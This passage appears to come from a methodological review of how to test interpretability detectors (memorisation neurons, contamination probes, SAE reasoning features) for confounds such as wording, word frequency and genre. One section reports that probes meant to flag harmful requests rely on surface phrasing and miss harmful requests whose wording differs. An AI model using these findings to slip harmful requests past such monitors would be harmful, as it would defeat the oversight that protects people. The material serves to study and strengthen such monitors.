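Shi and colleagues also replaced the matched members with random ones from the same sources. This changed some AUROCs by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUROC of an attack based on the model's average confidence rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A confound can therefore hide a real signal as well as imitate one. If the memorised passages in a test set use more difficult language than the others, a neuron that does detect memorisation could appear not to.

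### Checks for a memorisation detector

The easiest check is to train a text-only classifier on the passages the researcher used to choose the neuron, and test it on the same held-out passages as the neuron. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the neuron's accuracy could come from the text alone. A score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test is large enough. Near chance, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.013 with 1,000 texts in each group and about 0.04 with 100. With Slonski's 100 pairs, a score of 0.58 would still be compatible with chance. Training on so few texts would also make it hard for the classifier to learn a real difference.

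For memorisation, we should expect the text-only score to be above chance on natural text, because whether a model memorises a passage depends partly on the passage. Repetitive and widely copied texts are easier to memorise. This is true even though it can be random whether a document comes just before or just after a saved checkpoint. A researcher can therefore reduce the difference between memorised and unmemorised passages, but probably can't eliminate it.

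Matching each memorised passage with an unmemorised one of the same genre can reduce confounding, but groups that are similar on average can still differ in their most unusual texts. Das and colleagues found this in a collection of image captions, even though its creators had tried to match the two groups and had trained a classifier to find captions that were hard to tell apart. A method that used only the text identified 8.9% of the training captions at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best membership-inference attack identified 2.5%. The clues in the text included a few Russian letters. Such differences matter for a detector with a high threshold, because unusual texts may make up most of what it flags.

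A researcher can also hold out whole genres, for example by choosing the neuron and its threshold using speeches and scripture, then testing it on memorised and unmemorised licences. A neuron that responds to oratory should fail this test. When Das and colleagues ensured that no author appeared in both the training and test data, the text-only AUROC for books fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Much of the remaining signal probably came from the books' dates, since a difference in date can hold across all authors. In OLMo-Detect, the score of the best attack trained on labelled examples fell from 0.68 to 0.61 when it was tested on a source it had not trained on.

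### Random insertion

All these checks work only if someone thinks of the right differences to look for. Inserting randomly chosen texts into the training data removes this problem. Chance alone decides which texts the model is trained on and how often, so no property of the text can be systematically linked to the label.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of models this way, with 1 or 8 billion parameters. They started with ordinary web text and added book passages, biographies and questions from standard tests. They chose at random how many copies of each text to insert, from none to 256. They also removed matching documents from the rest of the training data so that the counts would be accurate. For comparison, they trained standard models without insertions.

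These are the AUROCs of the simple loss attack on the largest model with insertions, with the texts that it never saw as non-members:

| Copies inserted | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | Test questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A passage's presence in the training data is barely detectable if it appeared once but obvious if it appeared 64 times. This helps explain how a neuron could separate the Gettysburg Address from ordinary speeches so well when membership inference attacks on typical training text do little better than chance. Results for famous passages are therefore weak evidence about text that appeared in training only once or twice.

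A researcher could repeat Slonski's search on these models by comparing passages inserted 256 times with passages never inserted. The comparison should include all of those passages, not only those the model can recite, because selecting recited passages would put the easiest ones to memorise in one group and bring back the differences that the random draw removed. The same search on a standard model should find no more than would be expected by chance.

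Random insertion doesn't rule out the model's confidence as an explanation. Training on a passage 256 times makes the model more confident about it, so a neuron that tracks confidence would still pass the check.

### Subtracting what paraphrases give away

Most researchers can't train a model from scratch, so they need a way to correct for differences in the text. Rupa and Andy (2026) propose one in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They wanted to know whether "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget a text, remove the text from the model or only stop the model from reciting it. To test this, they needed a probe that detects memorisation in general, not just memorisation of the texts it was trained on.

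The researchers started with texts to which a model assigns a high probability, such as software licences, and wrote two paraphrases of each with a much lower probability. For the MIT licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", one paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions" and the other "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". They placed 24 neutral openings before each text and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

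At each layer, they trained a probe to separate the originals from the first paraphrases, leaving out one text and its paraphrase. They then tested the probe on the pair they had left out, and repeated this for every text. To estimate how much of the accuracy came from ordinary differences in wording, they did the same with the two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. Their measure of memorisation at a layer is

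gap = accuracy(original vs first paraphrase) − accuracy(first vs second paraphrase)

At the last layer of Pythia-70M, for example, the two accuracies were 0.992 and 0.455, a gap of 0.537. Averaged over layers, the gap was +0.35 for Pythia-70M, +0.30 for Mistral-7B and +0.19 for GPT-2 Medium. The correction was important for Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Medium because the probe could tell two unmemorised paraphrases apart in their middle layers, with accuracies of roughly 0.8 and 0.7 respectively.

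A randomly initialised Pythia-70M, which has memorised nothing, should have a gap of about zero. But on the same seven texts, its average gap was more than half that of the trained model:

| Gap | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average over layers | +0.323 | +0.188 |
| Highest | +0.643 (layer 4) | +0.327 (layer 1) |
| Last layer | +0.241 | −0.042 |

The untrained model's gap must come from differences in the text that the subtraction didn't remove. One such difference may be that the original MIT licence grants permission, while both paraphrases refuse it. A probe could use this to separate the original from either paraphrase, but not the paraphrases from each other, so it would count in full towards the gap. The probe could also use it on other licences if their paraphrases refuse permission too.

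Rupa and Andy note that the gap shrinks with depth in the untrained model but is largest in the later layers of the trained one, and they attribute this to training. That seems right, but training teaches a model much more than particular texts. A trained model's middle layers probably distinguish granting from refusing much better than its first layer does, and an untrained model can't have learned to do this. The gap in the later layers could therefore come partly from this difference in meaning.

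A probe for memorised text, taken from a late layer of GPT-2 Medium, flagged only 14.9% of 19 unmemorised legal passages, so it wasn't simply detecting legal language. For Pythia-70M, when the memorised and control texts were matched for vocabulary, accuracy on held-out texts was between 0.59 and 0.73. That is above chance but well below the scores on the original texts, which suggests that vocabulary contributed a good deal to those scores.

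The number of memorised texts is also very small, with seven or eight for Pythia-70M, seven for GPT-2 Medium and five for Mistral-7B. The 24 openings add examples but no more memorised texts. For GPT-2 Medium, the average gap ranged only from 0.18 to 0.20 when the openings were resampled, but results for individual held-out texts ranged from 0.10 to 0.25.

A larger test used 4,000 documents from the Pile. Rupa and Andy compared the 30 that Pythia-70M reproduced best with documents it reproduced worst, keeping the same mix of sources in each group. The gap reached +0.413. This confirms that the texts were in the training data. But 28 of the 30 came from GitHub, where files range from standard licences to unusual code, so matching by source doesn't ensure that the groups contain the same kinds of file.

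The groups also differ greatly in predictability. The model correctly predicted 98% of tokens in the first group and 35% in the second. The correction can't remove this difference, because it compares one set of hard-to-predict documents with another. These results are good evidence that the probe detects a property memorised texts share, but that property could still be predictability.

### A placebo for depth

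*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter condition for testing whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, which would inflate its score. The test needs a suspect set of questions and a reference set that the model hasn't seen. The two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that someone who sees only the texts can't do better than chance at guessing which set a text came from.

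Braun describes three ways to get such sets. Only random insertion is exact. A researcher can also commission new questions that closely match the old ones, or use a part of the training collection that the developers held back. Both of these methods are approximate, so they need a text-only check. On WikiMIA, a text-only classifier was 86% accurate, so the protocol gives no verdict.

Subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from a probe's is an unreliable way to measure contamination. In simulations without any contamination, this method gave false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the text-only classifier used. With more features and the same number of texts, that classifier became less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison. Comparing a memorisation neuron with a weak text-only baseline could mislead in the same way.

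Braun therefore looks at how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. The embedding layer, before any attention or MLP block, encodes only which tokens are in the text. If the model recognises a question, information about that recognition has to appear in later layers. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the accuracies at different depths. The weights add up to zero, so any contribution to accuracy that is the same at every depth cancels out.

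Ordinary differences between texts can also become easier or harder to detect with depth. To correct for this, Braun splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ in some surface feature. The model has seen neither group, so this comparison is a placebo. The split is chosen to give about the same accuracy at the embedding layer as the real comparison. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

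| Comparison | Embedding layer | Last layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect vs reference | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Placebo | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.07 |

The adjusted result is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. To test whether this could be due to chance, Braun shuffles the labels of the suspect and reference questions many times, recalculating the result each time.

On two parts of the Pile, where text-only accuracy was close to 50%, the method found nothing. The most informative test used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately inserted some questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and randomly held back others. Text-only accuracy was about 51%. Braun tested two numbers of copies, using either the full record or only the question:

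| Copies | Text used | p, placebo treated as exact | p, placebo's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |

The first p-value suggests a detection, but its calculation assumes that the placebo result is exact, when that result depends on a random split. Braun repeated the split eight times for each test and found that the placebo result varied more than the shuffled results did. For the test with p = 0.0075, the standard deviation of the placebo result was 1.31 times that of the shuffled results.

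A rough calculation shows how much the placebo's variance matters. If the shuffled results follow a bell curve, a one-sided p of 0.0075 puts the real result about 2.43 standard deviations above their mean. Including the placebo's variance multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65, so the result is only 1.47 standard deviations above the mean. That gives a p of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745. It was also odd that 7 copies gave a stronger result than 50.

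The method therefore didn't detect contamination in any of these tests. But the PIQA questions were in the training data, so these are missed detections and not evidence of a clean model. The placebo protects against false alarms, but its noise makes a small effect hard to see.

### Why the two studies disagree

Repetition is probably part of the explanation. Rupa and Andy's texts include the MIT, Apache and GPL licences, which appear in a great many software projects. Benchmark questions usually appear far less often. Braun cites an earlier activation probe that had an AUROC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, but only 0.54 on questions inserted once and 0.52 on questions inserted twice.

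But repetition can't easily explain why Braun found nothing at 50 copies. In the largest Hubble model, the simple loss attack reached 0.86 on test questions with only 16 copies. That model's size helps it memorise, but it also trained on a very large amount of text, which reduces the effect of each copy. Factors other than the number of copies also matter, since in OLMo-Detect the better attacks averaged 0.90 on worked maths solutions that each appeared little more than once in the training data.

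Braun's inserted and withheld PIQA questions came from a random split, so differences in genre, meaning or date could hardly contribute to any gap between them. In Rupa and Andy's comparisons, the originals differ from the controls in wording and predictability, and sometimes in meaning, so the gap between them probably overstates memorisation.

Braun's results also weaken the argument from depth. On WikiMIA, the placebo's accuracy varied by 13 to 29 percentage points between layers and peaked in the middle of the network, although the model had seen neither group of texts. A trained model can therefore make ordinary differences between texts easier to detect in its middle layers. An untrained model can't show how large this effect is, so a placebo in the trained model is the better comparison.

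The Hubble models could help settle the disagreement. A researcher could train Rupa and Andy's probe on passages inserted 256 times and passages never inserted, then test it on passages held out of its training. If it still worked, differences in genre, date or paraphrasing couldn't be the reason. Repeating the test with 16, 4 and 1 copies would show how much repetition the probe needs to work.

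## Checking for particular words, word frequency and length

Passages from the same genre, source and period can still differ in how common their words are. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of frequent tokens and 10% of rare ones, whether or not the model has memorised the text. Suppose also that 80% of the memorised tokens in a test set are frequent, but only 40% of the unmemorised ones are. The neuron will be active on 74% of the memorised tokens (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%) and 42% of the unmemorised ones (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10%). This difference, a Cohen's d of about 0.69, comes entirely from word frequency.

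The effect disappears if the researcher compares frequent tokens only with frequent tokens, and rare ones only with rare ones. In this table, neuron A is the one just described, and neuron B responds to both frequency and memorisation:

| Tokens | A, memorised | A, unmemorised | B, memorised | B, unmemorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Rare | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
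| All | 74% | 42% | 82% | 40% |

Neuron B's overall gap is 42 percentage points, but the gap is only 10 points among frequent tokens and 20 among rare ones. If half of the tokens in each group were frequent, the overall gap would be 15 points. So neuron B carries some information about memorisation, but word frequency accounts for nearly two thirds of the overall gap.

### Comparing like with like

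To do this with a real neuron, a researcher must first count how often each token occurs in the training data, using the model's own tokenizer. This is possible for the Pythia models because the Pile is public. If a model's training data is secret, the researcher can count tokens in another large collection of web text instead. These counts will be less reliable for rare tokens but should be good enough to sort tokens into frequency bands.

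The frequency bands need to be narrow. A wide band might count both "the" and "river" as frequent, although "the" is hundreds of times more common, and a difference in word frequency between the groups within that band could still produce the result. Sorting by the frequency of the next token is also worthwhile, because some neurons, such as Stolfo and colleagues' token-frequency neurons, act on the model's prediction.

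Comparing words within narrow frequency bands doesn't control for a neuron that responds differently to equally common words. The strictest comparison uses a single token, such as "the" in memorised and unmemorised passages. Slonski's neuron 5422 passes an informal version of this test, because its activations on "the" form a separate cluster but still differ between memorised and unmemorised text. However, few words occur often enough for this comparison. With 5,000 tokens in each group, a word that makes up 3% of the text appears about 150 times per group, while most words appear once or twice, if at all.

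Comparing within a token also controls only for the current word, and a neuron can respond to earlier words through attention. Some evidence suggests this matters for memorisation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs, and it produced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them. They found that the weights of one attention head in layer 1 had an especially strong influence on these 442 paragraphs, and that this head attends mostly to rare, distinctive tokens.

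Such tokens can be important for recall. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token made the model reproduce 45 fewer tokens correctly, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the part the model had to produce. A neuron that receives this head's output might therefore respond to distinctive words earlier in a passage. If memorised passages contain more of these words, the neuron could separate memorised from non-memorised passages even when the current token is the same.

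### Adjusting for several properties at once

Sorting tokens by frequency, position and length all at once would leave very few in each band. A regression can adjust for all of them together:

activation = β₀ + β₁ · memorised + β₂ · log(frequency) + β₃ · position + β₄ · word piece + β₅ · length + error

Here "memorised" is 1 or 0, and "word piece" is 1 if the token continues a word, like "ffe" in "giraffe". Position matters because the model has more context later in a passage and usually predicts better there. Length is the number of tokens in the passage. It matters most when a passage's score is its highest activation. The coefficient β₁ estimates how much the label adds with the other properties held equal.

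Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.5 higher on memorised tokens, and the groups otherwise differ only in word frequency. Memorised tokens are about six times as common, a difference of 0.8 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If each tenfold increase in frequency raises the activation by 0.5, frequency accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the gap, which leaves 0.1 for β₁.

Tokens from one passage are not independent, so the researcher should estimate the uncertainty in β₁ by resampling whole passages. The researcher can also check whether including the label improves predictions of the activation in passages held back from the fit. If it doesn't, the label adds little information beyond the word counts.

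This equation assumes that activation changes linearly with the logarithm of frequency. If the true relationship is curved, β₁ can include part of the effect of frequency, which could then be mistaken for memorisation. Allowing the frequency term to curve helps, as does giving each of the most common tokens its own constant, which would handle a neuron like 5422.

### When adjustment removes real signal

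Word frequency is different from the number of times a passage appeared in training. Containing a common word such as "the" doesn't cause a model to memorise a passage, but repeated exposure to the passage does, as the Hubble models show. A researcher who adjusts for the number of copies of a passage may therefore remove the effect they are looking for.

A model might be able to recite 950 of 1,000 passages that appeared 100 times in training, but only 20 of 1,000 that appeared once. That leaves only 50 frequently copied passages that it can't recite, and it may get just a token or two wrong in many of those. A neuron that tracked how well the model has memorized a passage would be high on nearly all 1,000 frequently copied passages, so comparing recited and unrecited passages within that group could make an excellent detector look useless.

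The frequency of a short phrase can be a confound or a measure of exposure to a particular passage, depending on why the phrase is common. "Click here to" is common because it appears on many unrelated pages, so adjusting for its frequency removes a confound. "Four score and seven" is common mainly because people keep copying the Gettysburg Address, so its frequency largely measures exposure to the speech. Distinctive words are similar, since Stoehr and colleagues' results suggest that the model uses them to recall the passage.

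It makes sense to report the result with and without each adjustment. If a neuron's effect disappears after adjusting for the frequency of single words, there is little reason to think the neuron detects memorisation. If the effect disappears only after adjusting for the number of copies, the result is ambiguous. Randomly inserting passages into the training data avoids this ambiguity because it balances word frequency between the groups without adjustment for exposure.

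### Inserting words

Regression can only adjust for properties that someone has measured. Another approach is to write new text that contains the words a neuron responds to most strongly but not the target concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature could separate the two by responding to those words.

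Ma and colleagues compared web text from the Pile with each of two collections of reasoning text, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. They cut the texts into 64-token pieces and scored each piece by a feature's highest activation within it. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they usually took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d as candidates.

They then found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted them into the web text. Sometimes they added three single tokens, at the beginning, spread through the text or in place of random words. They also tried short sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They measured the change in activation as another Cohen's d, and classified each feature by its strongest response to any of these methods.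 These are the results for the 14 main combinations:

| Response to inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least slightly. The results varied considerably between models. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, between 43% and 56% responded, but only 1% to 8% responded strongly.

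A small response is weak evidence that a feature detects only words. Suppose a feature's average activation is 1 on web text and 3 on reasoning text, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. Inserting "wait" and "let" raises the average on web text to 1.5. That is a d of 0.25, enough to count as a response, but it closes only a quarter of the gap. The rest might come from other words, or from reasoning. Taking the strongest result from several methods also makes a response more likely. The large responses are much stronger evidence, since a few words changed the activation about as much as the difference between reasoning and web text.

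Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such words. They model an activation vector as the sum of two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", that always points in the same direction. The other is a reasoning component, spread over many directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. An SAE with an L1 penalty is trained to reconstruct the vector while keeping its features' activations small. In this simplified setting, the best solution reduces every component by a fixed amount and sets any component smaller than that amount to zero.

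If the amount subtracted is 0.3, a cue of size 1 becomes 0.7 and keeps 49% of its squared length. A reasoning component of the same typical size, spread evenly over four directions, keeps about 35% on average. If it is spread over 100 directions, each part is typically about 0.1, so almost all the parts become zero and about 0.04% of the squared length is left. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses the reasoning, even though both were equally strong.

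Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of how SAEs learn. It also doesn't apply directly to ordinary neurons, which have no such penalty. Neurons can still respond to cue words, but the reason must be different.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that barely responded to inserted words could still be responding to a style or a turn of phrase. To test this, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examine the text that activated each feature and guess what pattern it detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

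- text that had the pattern but involved no reasoning, which counted if the feature's activation was above half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples
- paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, which counted if the activation was below 5% of that maximum

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features from the main combinations this way, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

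This is good evidence that none of these features reliably detects reasoning on its own. But the standard is strict, because a handful of exceptions can make a feature fail even if it is right on most ordinary text. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification, so a mistake about what counts as reasoning could affect both. Anyone using this test should also run it on a feature known to represent its concept, to find out whether a good feature can pass.

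Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing reasoning text with other text. A feature might respond to both a cue word and some aspect of reasoning. Reasoning might also be spread across many features, or represented in a way that no single direction captures. They also stress that cue words can be a real part of how people express reasoning, so explanations based on language and reasoning don't always conflict.

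The same tests can be adapted to memorisation, except that paraphrasing a memorised passage should lower the detector's output, because the model has memorised the exact words. A reasoning detector's output should stay the same when a chain of reasoning is paraphrased. If the neuron's output stays high on a reworded Gettysburg Address that keeps the solemn style and the references to war and liberty, the neuron is probably responding to the style or subject. A fall is less informative, because the paraphrase is also harder to predict, so the output of a neuron that tracks confidence would fall too.

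For the insertion test, a researcher could add the neuron's strongest tokens, perhaps "hereby", "shall" and "Lord", to blog posts that the model has not memorised. Single words are safer than phrases here. "Four score and seven" is itself a memorised sequence, so a neuron that responds to it in the middle of a blog post may be working correctly. To avoid the problem with small responses, the researcher should also report how much of the normal gap the inserted words reproduce:

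share reproduced = (average with inserted words − average without) / (average on memorised text − average without)

For the feature that rose from 1 to 1.5 when its average on reasoning text was 3, this share is 0.25.

### Detectors of harmful requests

Dependence on particular words matters for safety because companies want to detect requests for help with weapons or crimes, and a probe on a model's activations can do this with little compute. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that read the last layer's vector at the end of a request. The probes were at least 98% accurate when the training and test requests came from the same datasets.

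They compared these probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which don't use the language model. These classifiers count how often each word or short sequence of words (an n-gram) occurs in harmful and harmless requests, then classify a new request by combining the evidence from all its n-grams. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore little evidence that a probe detects harm.

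The probes did far worse on harmful requests from other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate on its own datasets but detected only 41.7% of the requests in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained on a different collection, detected none of the HarmBench requests.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, so the phrasing alone was evidently enough to trigger them.

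GPT-4o then reworded some of these harmless requests to remove the shared phrasing, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This fits the idea that the probes rely on phrasing. But a probe that classified anything with unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would get the same result, and the failures on AdvBench and HarmBench make that a real possibility. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would help test this, since a probe that detects harm should still flag them.

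Alarming words can also cause the probes to flag harmless requests. Their false-positive rate was 40% to 80% on questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on the datasets tested, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes' training data had let the probes rely on easier cues.

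Vocabulary is a particular problem in biology, where researchers and would-be attackers use many of the same terms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that monitor conversations token by token for signs of weapons development. To test how much the probes relied on vocabulary, the team combined 64 alarming biological terms with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about a word's origin. A language model wrote the prompts, and another removed any that seemed even slightly suspicious, leaving 448.

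Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the usual biology tests, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so this weakness is not unique to simple probes. A neuron chosen by comparing weapons requests with everyday conversation would probably have the same weakness, because that comparison does not separate dangerous intentions from biological terms.

One remedy is to require evidence from more than one word. The researchers averaged a probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then trained it on the average of the eight highest windows, with an added penalty for uneven scores on harmless text. On the keyword prompts, this improved AUROC over an earlier token-by-token probe by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.7 for Qwen3 8B. The improvement may have been small partly because the windows overlap, so one alarming word can raise the scores of up to 16 of them.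 The new probe still flagged requests for advice about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

Some detectors do much better on these checks. Brzezinka tested whether activations in the Polish Bielik models show that a name is familiar. The study compared famous athletes, invented athletes and 42 real but obscure ones, and repeated the comparison with cities, writers and musicians. The obscure names matter because invented names may contain unusual letter combinations. A detector that responds only to odd spelling should fail to distinguish famous people from obscure ones with ordinary Polish names.

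The main detector measures how concentrated activity is across a whole MLP layer, rather than using one neuron. Each neuron's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the sum of all the squared activations. One measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which is 1 if only one neuron is active and 1/8,000 if 8,000 are equally active. The other is the entropy of the shares.

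Brzezinka also checked whether the number of tokens in a name could explain the results. The two smaller models split famous athletes' names into 3.2 tokens on average and invented ones into 3.9, so length alone gives some information about whether a name is famous or invented. The table shows AUROCs for athletes. The activation column gives the range over four models, using the better measure and layer for each model, and the other columns give the AUROCs for token count with the two tokenizers the models use.

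| Names compared | Activations | Token count, smaller models | Token count, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The second row is the strongest evidence because, in the larger models, the activations separate famous from obscure athletes nearly perfectly, while token count is almost useless for this. Similarly, token count was at chance for writers and musicians, but the activations still separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.95.

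It also helps that Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, after an instruction to answer in one sentence. Within each category, the prompts differ only in the name, so this token is always the same, as the single-token comparison requires.

The last row suggests that the detector doesn't measure only familiarity, because the models should have almost no information about either group. Some of the difference may be chance, since with this many names, choosing the best layer can produce an AUROC of about 0.70 even when the labels are shuffled. The larger models' scores of 0.81 and 0.82 are harder to explain by chance, and may reflect something odd about the invented names or a little familiarity with the obscure ones. Whatever the cause, a difference between invented and real names can't explain the near-perfect separation of famous from obscure people, since all of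 those names are real.

The wording of the question affected trained probes. The prompts used "Who is" for people and "What is" for cities, and in the largest model, a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.65 on musicians. When Brzezinka used the same neutral question for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in every model. Probes trained on cities still did worse on writers, with an AUROC of 0.82 in the largest model, so the wording explained only part of the difficulty in applying a probe to another category.

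None of these checks adjusts for how often each name appeared in training, nor should they for this purpose. Famous names are familiar to the model because they appeared often in its training data, so adjusting for frequency would remove the familiarity the detector is meant to find.

The detector is less useful for telling whether a model's answer is right than for telling whether the model knows the name. Brzezinka had each model answer five times about each famous athlete, and another language model judged the answers. Even by a lenient standard that ignored harmless omissions, the four models, from smallest to largest, got all five answers right for only 6, 16, 24 and 33 of the 42 athletes. Yet familiarity was almost equally easy to detect in all four. The smallest model's activations showed that it had seen the names, but it often invented achievements for the athletes.

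Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures were poor at separating correct answers from hallucinations. In the largest model, the better measure had an AUROC of 0.68, about the same as the 0.70 from the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. A trained probe reached 0.93, but only nine athletes in that comparison had a wrong answer, so Brzezinka treats the result as suggestive. The concentration measures' poor performance agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that activations are much better for detecting whether a model is recalling something about a subject than whether what it recalls is correct. The Bielik detector could flag athletes the model doesn't recognize, but not false claims about athletes it does recognize, such as that the footballer Robert Lewandowski won a world title.

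## Measuring how far a score depends on a named confound

Rewording texts or matching their word frequencies can show that a detector responds to something besides its target. A researcher who suspects a specific confound can also measure how much the detector's score depends on it.

### Why accuracy can't settle it

Klein's score is T + 0.5N, where T is 1 if the target is present and 0 if not, and N is defined the same way for the confound. The score depends on the confound but has a perfect AUROC of 1. The AUROC is also 1 for T + aN with any a between 0 and 1, because texts with the target score at least 1 and texts without it score at most a. Balancing the test set wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the AUROC is 1 for any mix of texts.

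Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trained probe's score may depend on a confound even if the probe could classify everything correctly without it. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. Suppose one activation carries the concept and another carries the confound. The hardest examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the easier ones are at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The first activation alone separates positives from negatives with 100% accuracy and a margin of 1. Weighting both activations equally puts the hard examples (1 + 1)/√2 from the boundary and the easy ones (3 − 1)/√2, so the margin grows to 1.41. Training therefore gives weight to both activations.

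Searching for a single neuron doesn't fit any weights, but it can still favor neurons that respond to the confound. When the target and the confound usually occur together, a neuron that responds to both often has a larger Cohen's d than one that responds only to the target.

Psychologists have long had this problem with questionnaires and exams. For example, a history exam with very long questions might mostly measure reading speed. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measurement reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. Support for construct validity includes convergent evidence that the measurement agrees with others of the same concept, and discriminant evidence that it doesn't simply track a neighbouring concept. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which covers social-science measures built from vector representations of text, uses discriminant validity as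 its primary diagnostic. It is a warning sign if a text's topic predicts the measure well.

### Four measures

Klein quantifies this idea for probes. Let ρ be the share of texts with the target that also have the confound, and suppose the same share of texts without the target lack the confound. The target and confound are uncorrelated when ρ is 0.5 and usually occur together when ρ is 0.9. The last column gives each measure's value for the score T + 0.5N.

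| Measure | How to calculate it | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | AUROC for T, on texts with the same ρ as the training texts | 1 |
| Leakage | ½ × (\|AUROC for N among texts with T = 1, minus 0.5\| + \|AUROC for N among texts with T = 0, minus 0.5\|) | 0.5 |
| Conflict | AUROC for T, using only texts where T and N differ | 1 |
| Edit shift | Mean change in score when an edit changes only N, divided by the gap between the mean scores for T = 1 and T = 0 | 0.5 |

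Leakage ranges from 0, when the score carries no information about the confound once the target is fixed, to 0.5. Leakage would also be 0.5 for T + 0.01N, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so only the edit shift recovers the size of a.

The gap used in the edit shift is measured on texts where T and N are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, the confound would widen the gap and make the shift look smaller. At ρ = 0.9, for example, the gap for T + 0.5N would be 1.4 instead of 1. A positive shift means that the score rises when the edit moves N towards the value that accompanied the target in training.

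The conflict measure does not detect the problem in this noiseless example, but real scores vary, and some texts with only the confound will outrank texts with only the target. The measure can also be high for a score that ignores the target completely. The score −N ranks these texts perfectly because each one has either the target or the confound, but not both. Klein therefore treats the conflict measure as a stress test, not as proof of validity.

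### Placebos and faulty edits

The edit shift needs pairs of texts that differ only in the confound, and these are hard to write. For one set of restaurant reviews, crowd workers had already rewritten the comments about food without changing the opinion of the service. For product reviews, Klein used a language model to replace phrases like "doesn't work" with ones like "fails", which removes the negation but keeps the meaning.

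Any edit to a text shifts its activations a little. Klein measured this with placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and so change neither the target nor the confound. These edits moved scores by a median of only 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between classes. Comparing against placebo edits matters most when averaging the absolute size of the changes, because that average is above zero even if the changes are pure noise.

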